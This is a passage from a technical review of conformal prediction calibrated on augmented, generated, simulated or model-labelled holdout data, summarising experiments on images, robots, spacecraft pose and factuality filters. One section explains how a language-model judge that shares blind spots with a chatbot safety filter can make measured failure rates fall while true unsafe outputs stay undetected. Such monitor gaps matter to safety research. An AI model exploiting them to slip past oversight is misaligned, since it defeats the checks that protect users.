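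Two p-values are enough to produce the worst case, an error rate of 2α. At α = 0.05, this happens if the second p-value equals 0.10 minus the first whenever the first is below 0.10, and equals the first otherwise. Both are uniform, but their average is exactly 0.05 in 10% of cases, which makes the error rate 10%. The error rate would be 5% if the two were always equal and 0.5% if they were independent. Versions of one image tend to be hard or easy together, so an error rate near or below α seems much more likely than 2α.

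Stutz and colleagues tested a related method that samples several labels for each holdout example instead of altering the input. With ten labels per example, average coverage was close to the 1−α target, which was 95% on simulated data and 73% on photographs of skin conditions.

They also describe a correction for sampled labels that nearly restores the original guarantee. It splits the holdout in two and computes averaged p-values for the true answers in the second part, using the first part as the holdout. It then uses the empirical distribution of these averages to convert each new average into a valid p-value, adding a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n₂)) to allow for sampling error, where n₂ is the size of the second part. Coverage is then at least (1−α)(1−δ) if the examples in the second part are independent.

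At strict targets, the margin can exceed α, and then every answer passes. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the second part alone must have at least 1,060 examples to avoid this. In the simulations, the correction made little difference, except that the extra split made coverage more variable.

A more efficient way to get the full 1−α is to use one minus the averaged p-value as an ordinary score. This is possible because the average depends only on the first part of the holdout and the case in question. Running split conformal prediction with this score on the second part gives the usual guarantee with no margin, and 19 examples in that part are enough at α = 0.05. The method also works for altered inputs if the system makes m versions of each case in the second part and of each new input.

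### Counting copies as groups

The same dependence occurs in data with natural groups, such as several measurements from each patient. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), by Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, is about conformal prediction for such data. In an augmented holdout, each real example and its copies form a group, and the groups are exchangeable even though the individual rows are not.

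The simplest valid method draws one row at random from each group and discards the rest. This leaves n exchangeable scores, and the guarantee applies to one randomly drawn row from a new group. For altered images, this means using one random version of each holdout image and altering the new image once in the same way. Coverage is at least 1−α, but the threshold depends on which versions are drawn.

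Keeping all the rows reduces this randomness. The rank must then allow for a whole new group instead of a single new row:

k = ⌈m(n+1)(1−α)⌉, out of mn rows.

The guarantee can be proved by adding the new group's m scores to the list, which then has m(n+1) scores. At least a share 1−α of them are at or below the k-th smallest. Since the groups are exchangeable, a random score from the new group is at or below that value with probability at least 1−α. The system does not have the new group's scores when it sets the threshold, but treating them as infinite cannot lower the k-th smallest value, so the guarantee still holds.

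With 100 images and ten versions of each, the 95% threshold is the 960th smallest of the 1,000 scores, whereas the naive rule takes the 951st. In the example with ten real cases and 100 copies of each, the required rank k is 1,045, which exceeds the 1,000 available rows, so the system correctly outputs every answer. A finite threshold requires n ≥ 1/α − 1 real examples, however many copies are made.

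This also explains the good coverage with sampled labels. In this notation, that method's threshold has exactly the rank k above, and the new case's label is one more draw of the same kind as the sampled ones. By the counting argument, the method therefore has guaranteed coverage of 1−α, not just 1−2α. The counting argument does not extend to averaging p-values over several versions of a new input, where the worst case above remains possible.

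If the deployed system cannot alter its inputs, one option is to give each holdout example the highest score among its versions, including the original. The threshold then covers the worst version of a new case with probability at least 1−α. The guarantee also holds for the unaltered input, because the original can't score higher than the worst version. This method produces larger prediction sets, especially if some alterations are severe.

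### Alterations inside the score

Altered copies can also improve the model's predictions instead of enlarging the holdout. Test-time augmentation runs the classifier on several versions of an input and combines the predictions into one. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, combine the predictions before computing the conformal score, so each holdout image contributes one score regardless of how many versions are used. New images go through the same steps, so coverage stays at 1−α or above.

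The method learns how much weight to give each alteration. It uses 20% of the labelled images for this and the other 80% to set the threshold. The two sets must be separate because the score must not depend on the holdout.

The paper justifies the method by noting that a fixed transformation preserves exchangeability. Several alterations are random, such as rotations by up to 10 degrees, but exchangeability still holds as long as every image gets its own independent draw.

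The main experiments used 12 alterations and three image collections. The score adds up the probabilities of the labels the model ranks above the candidate label, plus a random fraction of the candidate's own probability and a penalty for long lists. The table shows averages over ten random splits.

| Images | Target | Set size without alterations | Set size with alterations | Coverage without | Coverage with |
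|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 99% | 37.8 | 31.2 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95% | 5.6 | 4.9 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| iNaturalist, 10,000 species | 99% | 61.4 | 53.2 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| iNaturalist, 10,000 species | 95% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| CUB-Birds, 200 species | 99% | 15.3 | 14.0 | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| CUB-Birds, 200 species | 95% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 95.5% | 95.7% |

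The sets shrank on the two large collections without losing coverage. The gain on the bird images was small or absent, perhaps because that collection had only 2,827 labelled images for learning the weights and setting the threshold, compared with 25,000 for ImageNet.

Most of the improvement came from raising true labels that the model had ranked far down. Combining versions might move the true label from 200th place to 100th, which doesn't change ordinary accuracy but lets a conformal set leave out many wrong labels. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right in only 3% of the cases where the set shrank.

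With the same score but no penalty for long lists, ImageNet coverage without altered copies was 93.1% at a 95% target and 98.0% at a 99% target. Chance can't account for the gap of about two points at the 95% target, because the holdout had at least 20,000 images, so the implementation of that score probably departs from the standard procedure. Adding altered copies raised coverage to 94.3% and 98.5%, still below the targets.

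Shanmugam and colleagues also tested four kinds of image corruption that were absent from the holdout. Prediction sets were again smaller with alterations, but coverage fell below the target either way.

This approach requires running the classifier once per version of every new input and setting aside labelled images for the weights. The second requirement may matter more when the holdout is already too small. A simple average needs no weights and also reduced set sizes in most of the comparisons.

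### Alterations that leave the data distribution unchanged

In some cases the system can calibrate on altered copies without altering new inputs. Suppose microscope images have no natural orientation, so an image and its mirror image are equally likely. A new image then has the same distribution as a random choice between its two orientations, so the group rule with m = 2 guarantees 1−α for the unaltered image.

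This condition is stricter than the one for training, where an alteration only has to preserve the correct label. An upside-down photograph of a car still has the label "car", but such photographs are rare. Adding them to the training set may help the model, but in the holdout they change the distribution of the scores.

*Data augmented bootstrap* (Huang, 2026) gives a general theory that covers such symmetries and treats ordinary conformal prediction as the special case where the only symmetry is that the examples can be reordered. Adding other exact symmetries keeps coverage at 1−α, apart from a small rounding error. If a symmetry is only approximate, the loss of coverage depends on how far the distribution of altered scores is from that of unaltered scores.

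With one altered copy per example, comparing the two overall score distributions by Kolmogorov distance is enough. With several copies per example, Huang's general theorem has the stronger requirement that, given the actual dataset, the altered scores be distributed almost like the score of a fresh case. Exact copies of ten examples fail this condition because their scores take only ten values. The theorem is also too loose for most practical sample sizes. With 1,000 transformed datasets, one term of the bound is already about 14 percentage points, more than the 10 percentage points of error allowed by a 90% target.

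The experiments with conformal prediction gave mixed results:

- In simulated linear regressions with a 95% target and 50 altered copies per example, coverage was better than that of the standard method for small datasets, but the intervals were more conservative for large ones.
- For predicting the energy of molecules, the neural network already had the geometric symmetries built in. Huang instead randomised a slow step in the score, the search for similar training molecules. For a given amount of computing time this gave shorter intervals and slightly lower coverage.
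- For multiple-choice exam questions, the alteration was to shuffle the answer options. Calibrating the language model Qwen3-14B on shuffled questions brought no visible improvement.

Huang suspects that the order of the options already had little effect on the language model. If so, a shuffled question has almost the same score as the original, and the copies are nearly exact duplicates. This suggests that, in general, copies made using a true symmetry add new information about the scores only if the model is sensitive to changes that make no difference to the task.

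### Augmentation during training only

Altered copies in the training set don't affect the guarantee, which holds for any model fixed before calibration. A poorly chosen alteration can make the prediction sets larger but doesn't lower coverage.

*Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ahamed, Amireskandari and colleagues, 2025) presents training augmentation as a possible threat to exchangeability, although the study altered only the 10,017 training images, not the 2,004 holdout images or the 501 test images. Ahamed and colleagues trained two neural networks, ResNet-50 and CoaT, with five augmentation policies to grade retinal damage from photographs on a scale from 0 to 4. The target coverage was 90%.

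| Training policy | ResNet-50 coverage | ResNet-50 accuracy | CoaT coverage | CoaT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 83.6% | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| Flips, brightness and contrast | 89.8% | 82.0% | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| CLAHE (local contrast enhancement) | 89.6% | 77.8% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| CutMix (patches pasted between images) | 88.4% | 83.2% | 89.4% | 83.8% |
| Mixup (blends of two images) | 89.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 84.2% |

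The data don't support Ahamed and colleagues' suggestion that CoaT with Mixup, the only combination they describe as clearly meeting the target, may best preserve exchangeability. That combination exceeds the target by two images, and with 501 test images and 2,004 holdout images, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points even if all the images are exchangeable. Nine of the ten figures are below 90%, but they are not independent evidence, because all the models share one holdout set and one test set. A slightly hard test set would lower all ten figures.

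The differences in set size are more informative, though the paper shows them only in a bar chart without exact figures. For ResNet-50, contrast enhancement gave the largest sets and Mixup the smallest. For CoaT, the sizes were similar across policies, with slightly larger sets for CutMix. ResNet-50 with contrast enhancement also had the lowest accuracy of all, at 77.8%, yet its coverage of 89.6% was among the closest to the target.

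The split kept all photographs of a patient in the same subset, so the model is not tested on patients it has already seen. But if the holdout contains several photographs of one patient, they are not independent, much like altered copies of one image. The 2,004 images then provide somewhat less information than 2,004 independent ones would, and the true standard deviation is a little above 1.5 points.

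## Holdouts made by generative models and simulators

An altered copy starts from a real example, so it keeps at least some of that example's difficulty. A generative model or a simulator can produce examples that have no real original. The user then decides what to generate, how many examples of each kind to include, and which settings to use, and each choice affects the distribution of the holdout scores.

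### Why generated examples have different scores

Rare cases are the most obvious problem, because a generator learns mainly from what is common in its training data and a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. Suppose the generator never produces the kind of case that makes up 5% of deployment, and the model always gets those cases badly wrong. At a 90% target, the threshold covers 90% of the other 95%, so coverage is 85.5%. At a 99% target, coverage is about 94%, and the error rate is about six times the intended 1%.

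Generated inputs also tend to be cleaner than real ones. Many text-to-image generators have a guidance setting that pushes each image towards the prompt, and a high value makes the images clearer and more typical but less varied. A renderer produces sharp images unless somebody adds sensor noise and lens flare. Models usually have lower nonconformity scores on such inputs.

The labels come from the prompt or the simulated scene, and the image is made to match them, whereas a person labels a real photograph after looking at it. If the generator draws the wrong thing, the holdout contains a wrong label, which often makes the threshold more cautious. But borderline images, on which human annotators would disagree, will mostly be missing, and in deployment those tend to have high scores. The user also sets the class proportions, so the holdout can't be used to estimate how often each class occurs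 in deployment.

Finally, the generator and the model under test may have learned from the same images, in which case the generator will tend to produce images the model already recognises. In the extreme case, the model itself supplies the holdout labels. Suppose a classifier always gives its first choice a probability of 99% but is right in only 80% of real cases. If the holdout labels are sampled at random from the classifier's probabilities, its first choice is right 99% of the time on the holdout. A 95% coverage target then produces prediction sets that contain only the first choice, so coverage in deployment is 80%.

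### Thirty image classes and two generators

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) presents a calibration method that combines real and generated data and keeps a guarantee. Its baselines calibrated an image classifier on a few real images alone or on many generated images alone. The classifier was CLIP, which compares images with written labels, and it had to choose among 30 ImageNet classes. Each class had its own threshold, set on either 15 real images or 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The target coverage was 95%, and each of the 100 trials used 500 real test images per class.

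A 95% target requires at least 19 images. With only 15 real images, every set contained all 30 labels, so coverage was 100%. At a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the 15 scores, which gives an expected coverage of 15/16, or 93.75%. The sets then averaged between 2.7 and 6.8 labels, depending on the class.

Calibrating on the generated images at the 95% target produced small prediction sets, averaging 1.7 to 4.8 labels, but coverage on real images was below 95% for 22 of the 30 classes and below 90% for 11. Average coverage across all classes was about 86%, so the error rate was nearly three times the intended 5%.

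Bashari and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer generator, FLUX.1. The table lists some of the classes and how often the classifier's top prediction among the 30 labels was correct on real images.

| Class | Coverage, Stable Diffusion | Coverage, FLUX.1 | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 95.2% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Papillon (a toy dog) | 83.6% | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Jay | 80.4% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
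| Rock beauty (a reef fish) | 68.5% | 87.9% | 66.6% |
| Siberian husky | 56.7% | 61.1% | 87.3% |
| Barracouta (a fish) | 99.3% | 99.9% | 4.4% |
| Admiral | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Lighters were the best-matched class with Stable Diffusion, but coverage for them fell to 67% with FLUX.1, while coverage for papillons rose. The average over all classes was about 84% with FLUX.1, slightly lower than with the older generator. A successful check of one generator is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same prompts and classifier. Current generators may produce more realistic pictures than these two, but the pictures won't necessarily have more realistic scores.

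The classifier's first choice was right for 87.3% of real husky photographs, but the conformal sets contained the right label for only 56.7%. The conformal procedure therefore removed a correct first choice for at least 30% of the photographs. Raising the coverage target to 98% increased coverage for huskies to only 69.7%.

A class can be hard for the classifier without being a problem for calibration. The classifier almost never ranked "barracouta" or "admiral" first on real images. The threshold was still high enough for barracoutas, because the generated images of them were evidently hard as well, but it was far too low for admirals.

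The prompt probably explains the result for admirals. ImageNet's admiral is a butterfly, but a prompt for a photo of an admiral will probably produce a naval officer. The classifier also relies on the word, so it would match the label very well to the officers and very badly to the butterflies. Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a text encoder from the CLIP family, so it is not surprising that the generator and classifier make the same error. The prediction sets for real images of admirals still averaged 3.6 labels, about as many as for other classes, so their size did not indicate that the right label was nearly always missing.

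### An older survey as the substitute

In a second experiment, Bashari and colleagues used older real data in place of generated data. The task was to predict a person's healthcare use from 139 features in the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. They trained a neural network on one panel of respondents, used the next panel as the large substitute holdout, and treated the third as the population of interest. Each age group had 1,000 examples from the second panel and 15 from the third.

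Thresholds based on the older panel alone gave coverage close to the 90% target, with less variation between trials than thresholds based on 15 current respondents. This is plausible because the older panel contains real people's medical bills, including the rare very expensive ones, and the survey asked both groups the same kinds of questions. The remaining difference comes from changes between the panels.

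The older panel matched well, but nothing guaranteed that it would. A sudden change in prices or access to care would make it misleading, and nobody could detect this from the panel alone. Still, real data from a neighbouring period or population, where they exist, seem a better first choice than a generator because their upper tail comes from real cases.

### Photographs of a spacecraft

A spacecraft approaching a damaged satellite needs the satellite's pose (its position and orientation). Exact poses are very difficult to measure in orbit, but they are available for rendered images. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) tested whether a conformal threshold calibrated on rendered images remains valid on photographs.

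Their system works as follows:

1. A neural network, trained only on rendered images, marks 11 known points of the satellite in each image and gives a confidence for each mark.
2. The score of an image is the largest value, over the 11 points, of the confidence times the error in pixels. It is high when the network is confidently wrong about any one point.
3. The threshold τ turns each mark into a disk with radius τ divided by the confidence.
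4. The output is the set of all poses that would place every point inside its disk. If the disks contradict one another, this set is empty.

The test images were laboratory photographs of a mock-up, 6,740 under diffuse light (Lightbox) and 2,791 under a harsh direct lamp (Sunlamp). The table gives the results for thresholds set on rendered images. A silent failure is a nonempty set that leaves out the true pose.

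| Target | Photographs | Coverage | Empty sets | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lightbox | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | Lightbox | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 80% | Sunlamp | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | Lightbox | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

At a 95% target, however, the rendered threshold passed, with coverage of 96.6% and 96.8%. Someone who tested only that target would have concluded that rendered images were good enough.

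Chenni and colleagues stress that a silent failure cannot be detected from the output. The size of the disks depends on the threshold and the network's confidence. If the network is as confident on photographs as on renderings but makes larger errors, the disks look normal but are in the wrong place, and the mistake can be found only by comparing them with the true pose.

That is right for a single image, but over many images the share of empty sets gives some warning. An empty set cannot contain the true pose, so under a valid guarantee the share is at most α. It is higher in all six rows of the table. At the 90% target on Lightbox, for example, it is 11.6% over 6,740 images, clearly above the 10% limit. An operator could notice this without labels, though frames from a single approach resemble one another and would provide much weaker evidence than the same number of separate photographs.

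The proposed remedy is to make the rendered holdout look like photographs. Chenni and colleagues trained image-translation models on rendered images and unlabelled photographs, one model for each kind of lighting. The models change textures and light but are meant to leave the satellite's outline in place, so the known pose remains the correct label. The network and the score are unchanged.

At the 90% target, thresholds from translated images covered between 92.4% and 93.6% of photographs, depending on the lighting and the translation model. Silent failures fell to about 3%. Pose estimates became less accurate because the larger disks admit more poses. On Lightbox, the median error in position rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres with CycleGAN, one of the two translation models.

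However, the translated images did not reproduce the real score distribution. When the target fell from 90% to 70%, coverage on Lightbox only fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. At a 95% target, coverage was slightly too low, at 94.5% on Lightbox and 93.7% on Sunlamp with CycleGAN. Most photographs were therefore easier for the network than the translated images, but a few were harder than nearly all of them. A holdout like this can seem difficult enough on average and still fail at strict targets.

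The test was also favourable, as Chenni and colleagues acknowledge, because the unlabelled photographs used to train the translation models came from the same collections as the test images. Before launch, a mission might have only photographs of a mock-up, and the light in orbit could differ from both lamps. Chenni and colleagues present the recovered coverage as an empirical result on this dataset, without a formal guarantee for other satellites or conditions.

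### Certificates from simulated robots

Robotics researchers often have a simulator that can run a controller thousands of times. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) record one number from each run, such as a total cost or a 1 for failure, and treat these numbers as independent draws from the same distribution. The statistical methods used for real holdouts then apply, however complicated the robot is.

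One of their bounds closely resembles the high-probability version of split conformal prediction. With 100 runs, the 75th smallest cost is an upper bound on the 70th percentile of the cost, with at least 80% confidence. Another bound limits a controller's failure rate to at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, if it completes 1,000 runs without failure.

These statements are about the simulator. They carry over to the robot under the explicit assumption that the simulator exactly represents the random behaviour the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues say this never quite holds in practice, and they also derive versions that tolerate a specified amount of mismatch.

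In their experiments, they computed bounds from batches of 100 runs, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the bounds with a reference value from 10,000 further runs in the same simulator. The bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. This confirms the mathematics, but it could not have revealed a difference between simulated and real robots. The only source of randomness was the robot's starting position. A controller that fails on a slippery floor would have a failure rate near zero in a simulator without slippery floors, and more runs would only make that estimate more precise.

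Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, work with two models of the same machine. One is a simple set of equations f that engineers can use to design a controller, and the other is a detailed simulator f̂ with random disturbances w. For every state x and control input u, they find a function γ that satisfies, with a stated confidence,

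|E[f̂(x,u,w)] − f(x,u)| ≤ γ(x,u).

A controller designed for the equations plus a disturbance of size γ should then also work in the detailed simulator. The motivation is a controller from earlier work that ignored the simulator's randomness. When it steered a small wheeled robot around obstacles, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision.

Despite the title, the guarantee extends only from the equations to the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality. In principle, the same calculation could compare the simulator with a physical robot, but it needs repeated trials for many combinations of state and input. Testing every combination of 1,000 states and 10 inputs 100 times would take a million trials. A simulator can run them, but a physical robot would have to start each one from a precisely chosen state.

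### Filtering the generated examples

A conformal rule can set the cut-off for removing poor generated examples. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to data that will enlarge a training set. A generator produces several new versions of each real example. A trusted but expensive measure of quality, such as human judgement, is available for some versions, and a cheaper automatic measure is available for all of them.

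For each example with trusted ratings, the method finds the lowest cut-off on the proxy measure that lets through at most ρ poor versions. These cut-offs are the conformal scores. A high quantile of them, adjusted to the kind of example, becomes the cut-off for the rest of the data. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.1, for instance, the method is meant to let through at most one poor version for at least 90% of the real examples.

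This is useful for training, where the data don't have to follow the deployment distribution. Wu and colleagues report that F1, a measure of classification accuracy, improved by up to 40 percentage points over training without generated data and by up to 4 points over other filters.

The certificate covers the wrong property for a holdout, because it limits how many poor examples remain without constraining which good ones do. A filter that rejects everything satisfies it, as does one that keeps only plain, typical examples. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that a quality measure based on similarity to the originals could favour near-copies over the variety of real data.

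Filtering can make calibration worse. Suppose a generator reproduces the deployed scores exactly, and a filter discards the 5% of examples with the highest scores because they look like mistakes. This has the same effect as a generator that never produces the hardest 5% of cases, and coverage drops from the 90% target to 85.5%. A filter may well discard high-scoring examples, because strange-looking examples are among the most likely both to be rejected and to have high scores.

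The filter's guarantee limits the share of poor examples in the holdout but doesn't ensure that the rest follow the deployment distribution, so the original problem remains. If a share b of the filtered holdout were poor and the rest matched deployment exactly, the error rate in deployment would be at most about α + b.

### Guarantees attached to the generator

A conformal rule can also restrict what a generator outputs. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot actions. Its generator turns camera images and an instruction into several candidate actions, and a separate scoring step picks the best. Sometimes all the candidates are unsafe, so a second model estimates the risk of the chosen action. If the estimate is above a conformal threshold, the robot does nothing.

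With a 5% limit, the robot acted in 78% of decisions in the main experiment. The median rate of safety violations among executed actions was about 3%, compared with 8.6% without the threshold. All calibration and testing, including the tests with changed conditions, took place in the LIBERO simulator. Violations were also defined by simulated force. With one force limit for all objects, 45% of actions counted as violations, because normal handling of some objects exceeded it. Limits based on expert demonstrations of each task reduced this to 8.6%.

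The paper claims a limit on the violation rate among executed actions, but the rule as stated doesn't guarantee this because it counts executed violations as a share of all decisions, including those in which the robot did nothing. If 5% of all decisions are executed violations and the robot acts in 78% of cases, then 6.4% of its actions are violations. The measured rates are mostly below 5% anyway. Singh and colleagues found that the limit on executed actions held in 86% of random splits of the data.

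Language and image generators can use similar rules, such as drawing candidates until a calibrated score indicates that at least one is acceptable, or withholding any output that scores badly. The certificate then guarantees that, for new prompts exchangeable with those in the holdout, the output meets the chosen standard with probability at least 1−α. This can be useful to someone who uses the output directly.

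Ensuring that a generator's outputs are acceptable does not make them a suitable holdout for another model. A generator could produce an acceptable photograph of a husky every time but always place the dog in bright snow. The selection step is also designed to remove hard cases. In the robot experiment, executed actions had roughly a third of the original violation rate because the rule had withheld the riskiest ones. Calibrating a new safety monitor on the executed actions alone would therefore use an easier set of cases than the robot meets before the rule is applied.

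## Holdouts labelled by votes or by models

When a language model or a vote among annotators labels real deployment inputs, the inputs follow the right distribution and the rank argument still holds, but it applies to the labeller's answers. The threshold therefore controls how often the system's output disagrees with the labeller.

Suppose a company calibrates a chatbot's safety filter and uses a language model as the judge of what counts as unsafe. At the chosen threshold, the judge fails 5% of all outputs. One point of this consists of safe outputs that it failed by mistake, so it has caught unsafe outputs amounting to 4% of the total. It has also passed another 4% that are in fact unsafe. The true failure rate is 8%:

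true rate = measured rate + missed failures − false alarms.

The judge labels 95% of the outputs correctly, but it labels half of the unsafe ones as safe. A larger holdout doesn't close the 3-point gap, just as it doesn't with synthetic examples.

A stricter threshold may not help much either. If the filter and the judge learned from similar data, the unsafe outputs that the judge passes will tend to get low risk scores from the filter too. Tightening the threshold then removes mostly the failures that the judge catches, so the measured rate can fall almost to zero while the true rate stays near 4%.

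### A vote among dermatologists

Stutz and colleagues developed their method of sampling labels for cases where experts disagree. Their main test used 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible from photographs of each case. A first place counted 1, a second place 1/2 and so on, with tied conditions splitting the score. The method added up each condition's scores and scaled the sums to total 1, which gave each condition a plausibility. The usual practice keeps only the most plausible condition as the label, which amounts to a majority vote.

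Prediction sets calibrated on the voted labels contained the voted label as often as intended. Stutz and colleagues also measured how often the sets contained a condition drawn at random according to the plausibilities, which is roughly the chance that a set includes a dermatologist's diagnosis. This coverage was on average about 10 points below the target of 72%. In one split of the data, it was 62% for a target of 73%.

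Suppose, for example, that the experts agree completely on half of the cases and divide 60 to 40 between two conditions on the rest, and that the model's probabilities match these shares exactly. The voted label always has a probability of at least 60%, so a 90% target gives sets that contain only the most likely condition. These sets always contain the voted label, but they contain a randomly chosen expert's label only 80% of the time. Because the vote removes the minority labels from the holdout, calibration doesn't raise the threshold to include them.

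The remedy is to draw each holdout label at random according to the plausibilities. In the example, 20% of the labels then match the minority opinion, and the 90% threshold has to rise until the sets include both conditions in the divided cases. With one draw per case, the holdout labels are exchangeable with an opinion drawn the same way for a new case, so the ordinary guarantee applies. Several draws per case repeat the same input, so calibration then requires the adjusted rank for altered copies.

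Using ten draws per case brought coverage up to the target and increased the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. That is a substantial increase, but the smaller sets had left out conditions that the experts considered highly plausible, such as melanoma.

The new guarantee still concerns expert opinion. Stutz and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee coverage of a patient's true condition without data that would often require invasive tests. If most dermatologists mistake a rare disease for a common one, labels sampled from their opinions will contain the same mistake.

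### When wrong labels do no harm

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, used holdout labels that were more variable than the labels to be covered, the reverse of the dermatology study. They took 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, calibrated on one person's label and measured coverage of the majority vote. The single annotator differed from the majority on about 5% of images. At a 90% target, coverage was about 93%, and the prediction sets were larger than clean labels would give.

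Wrong labels typically have high scores. If 5% of the labels are wrong and their scores all lie above the threshold, they make up half of the 10% of labels that the threshold may miss. The threshold must then cover 90 of every 95 correct labels, or 94.7%. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% of labels flipped at random, coverage was about 94%.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage stays at or above the target under several sets of conditions. When noise replaces labels with a random class, it is enough that the classifier ranks the classes in the right order and the score adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked at or above the candidate. For numerical answers, it is enough that the answers and the errors both have symmetric, single-peaked distributions and that the model's lower and upper estimates lie on the correct sides of the median. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal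 Prediction*, a later version of the paper, extends the analysis to losses other than a miss.

The extra caution can make prediction sets very large when there are many classes. Suppose 12% of the labels in a 1,000-class problem are replaced by random ones, and the target is 90% coverage. Correct labels can account for at most 88 percentage points, so the sets must also contain at least one in six of the random labels, which requires an average of about 167 labels per set. With ten classes, the same calculation gives fewer than two. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) addresses this problem, and *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* describes the standard method as often too cautious and proposes smaller sets. Such corrections require some knowledge of the label errors. For example, the correction in *Exploring the Noise Robustness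 of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) assumes that the errors are spread evenly over the classes at a known rate.

Wrong labels can also lower coverage. In another simulation, Einbinder and colleagues changed labels from the rarest classes to the most frequent one, as might happen when annotators record a rare abnormality as normal, and coverage fell below 90%. The classifier was trained on labels with the same errors. Coverage probably fell because the classifier had learned to predict the wrong labels, which therefore had low scores. A safety judge that passes subtle violations makes the same kind of error, and the parallel is particularly close if the system under test misses the same violations.

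If a labeller is wrong in at most a share ε of cases, calibrating at α − ε instead of α is a crude but sufficient repair, whatever the errors look like. It works because wrong labels can hide true misses in at most a share ε of cases. The repair is useless if ε is larger than α. (The 2022 version of the paper prints α + ε, which would make the threshold less cautious and appears to be a mistake.)

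### Language models as labellers

Published checks suggest that ε is often larger than α for factual claims. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compared labels from the model gpt-5.6-luna with those of two human annotators on claims from generated biographies. On 109 English claims, the model agreed with the humans 75.7% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. On smaller German and Hindi samples, which the annotators read in machine translation, the model agreed with them 85.9% and 83.1% of the time. The study did not use conformal prediction, but disagreement this high would rule out the α − ε repair at any usual target. Even the two humans disagreed on more than 10% of the English claims.

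Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, calibrated a factuality filter on machine labels and also examined human labels. Their system splits an answer into separate claims and scores each claim by how little support it gets from three other language models. GPT-4o labels the holdout claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The threshold is meant to remove every unsupported claim from at least 90% of answers, and the paper states that this guarantee is relative to the labels.

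On 125 biographies, 90.6% of answers met this standard according to GPT-4o's labels. But the filter removed every claim from 60% of the answers, and an empty answer counts as a success. Nearly a quarter of the remaining answers still contained a claim that GPT-4o had labelled unsupported. The filter kept only 3.1% of the supported claims.

To audit the labels, Rahali and colleagues compared a second judge, GPT-5.1, with human annotators on 200 claims. The published figures imply these counts:

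| | GPT-5.1: supported | GPT-5.1: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: supported | 151 | 21 |
| Humans: unsupported | 9 | 19 |

The judge's 85.0% agreement with the humans is slightly below the 86% it would have reached by calling every claim supported. The 85.0% was also calculated after a second review of the disagreements, which changed seven human labels. Nobody rechecked the claims on which the judge and humans had agreed, so any errors they shared would have remained in the labels.

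Rahali and colleagues conclude that the labels miss about one unsupported claim in three and that the true success rate may be lower than reported. The first conclusion doesn't quite follow because GPT-5.1 did not make the labels used for calibration. The direction of the error is also unclear. GPT-5.1 rejected 21 supported claims and missed only 9 unsupported ones, so its labels would give a failure rate of 20%, compared with 14% from the human labels. The effect on the filter depends on which claims the labeller gets wrong. Missing an unsupported claim makes the threshold too lax if the other models support the claim strongly, but has little effect if the filter would remove it anyway.

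Human checks of the claims that survive the filter are therefore more informative. In a separate study, annotators found 164 of 198 such claims (83%) supported. GPT-4o's labels had put the share between 82% and 87%, depending on the target, so there is no sign of a large bias. However, these figures are for single claims, and the guarantee is for whole answers.

Other studies differ in how close their labels come to the truth. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses gpt-5-nano to label claims and checks its labels against human ones. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automatically measures how closely an answer resembles reference answers written in advance. The loss it controls is how much the released answers differ from those references. An answer with one wrong date can resemble the reference closely, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that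 released answers are true.

Pang and colleagues also use a language-model judge, but only as the score that decides whether to release an answer. This is much less risky than using a judge to label the holdout data, where a poor judge changes which risk the guarantee bounds. The guarantee is valid for any fixed score, so a poor judge in that role makes the filter withhold more good answers without invalidating the guarantee.

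### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Machine labels can still help if people label a random subset of the inputs. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label and keep a guarantee about the true risk:

1. Let the machine label a large number N of real inputs. For each setting of the threshold, compute the average loss according to these labels.
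2. Have people label n further inputs from the same distribution, and let the machine label them too. The average machine loss minus the average human loss estimates the machine's bias.
3. Subtract this bias from the average in step 1.
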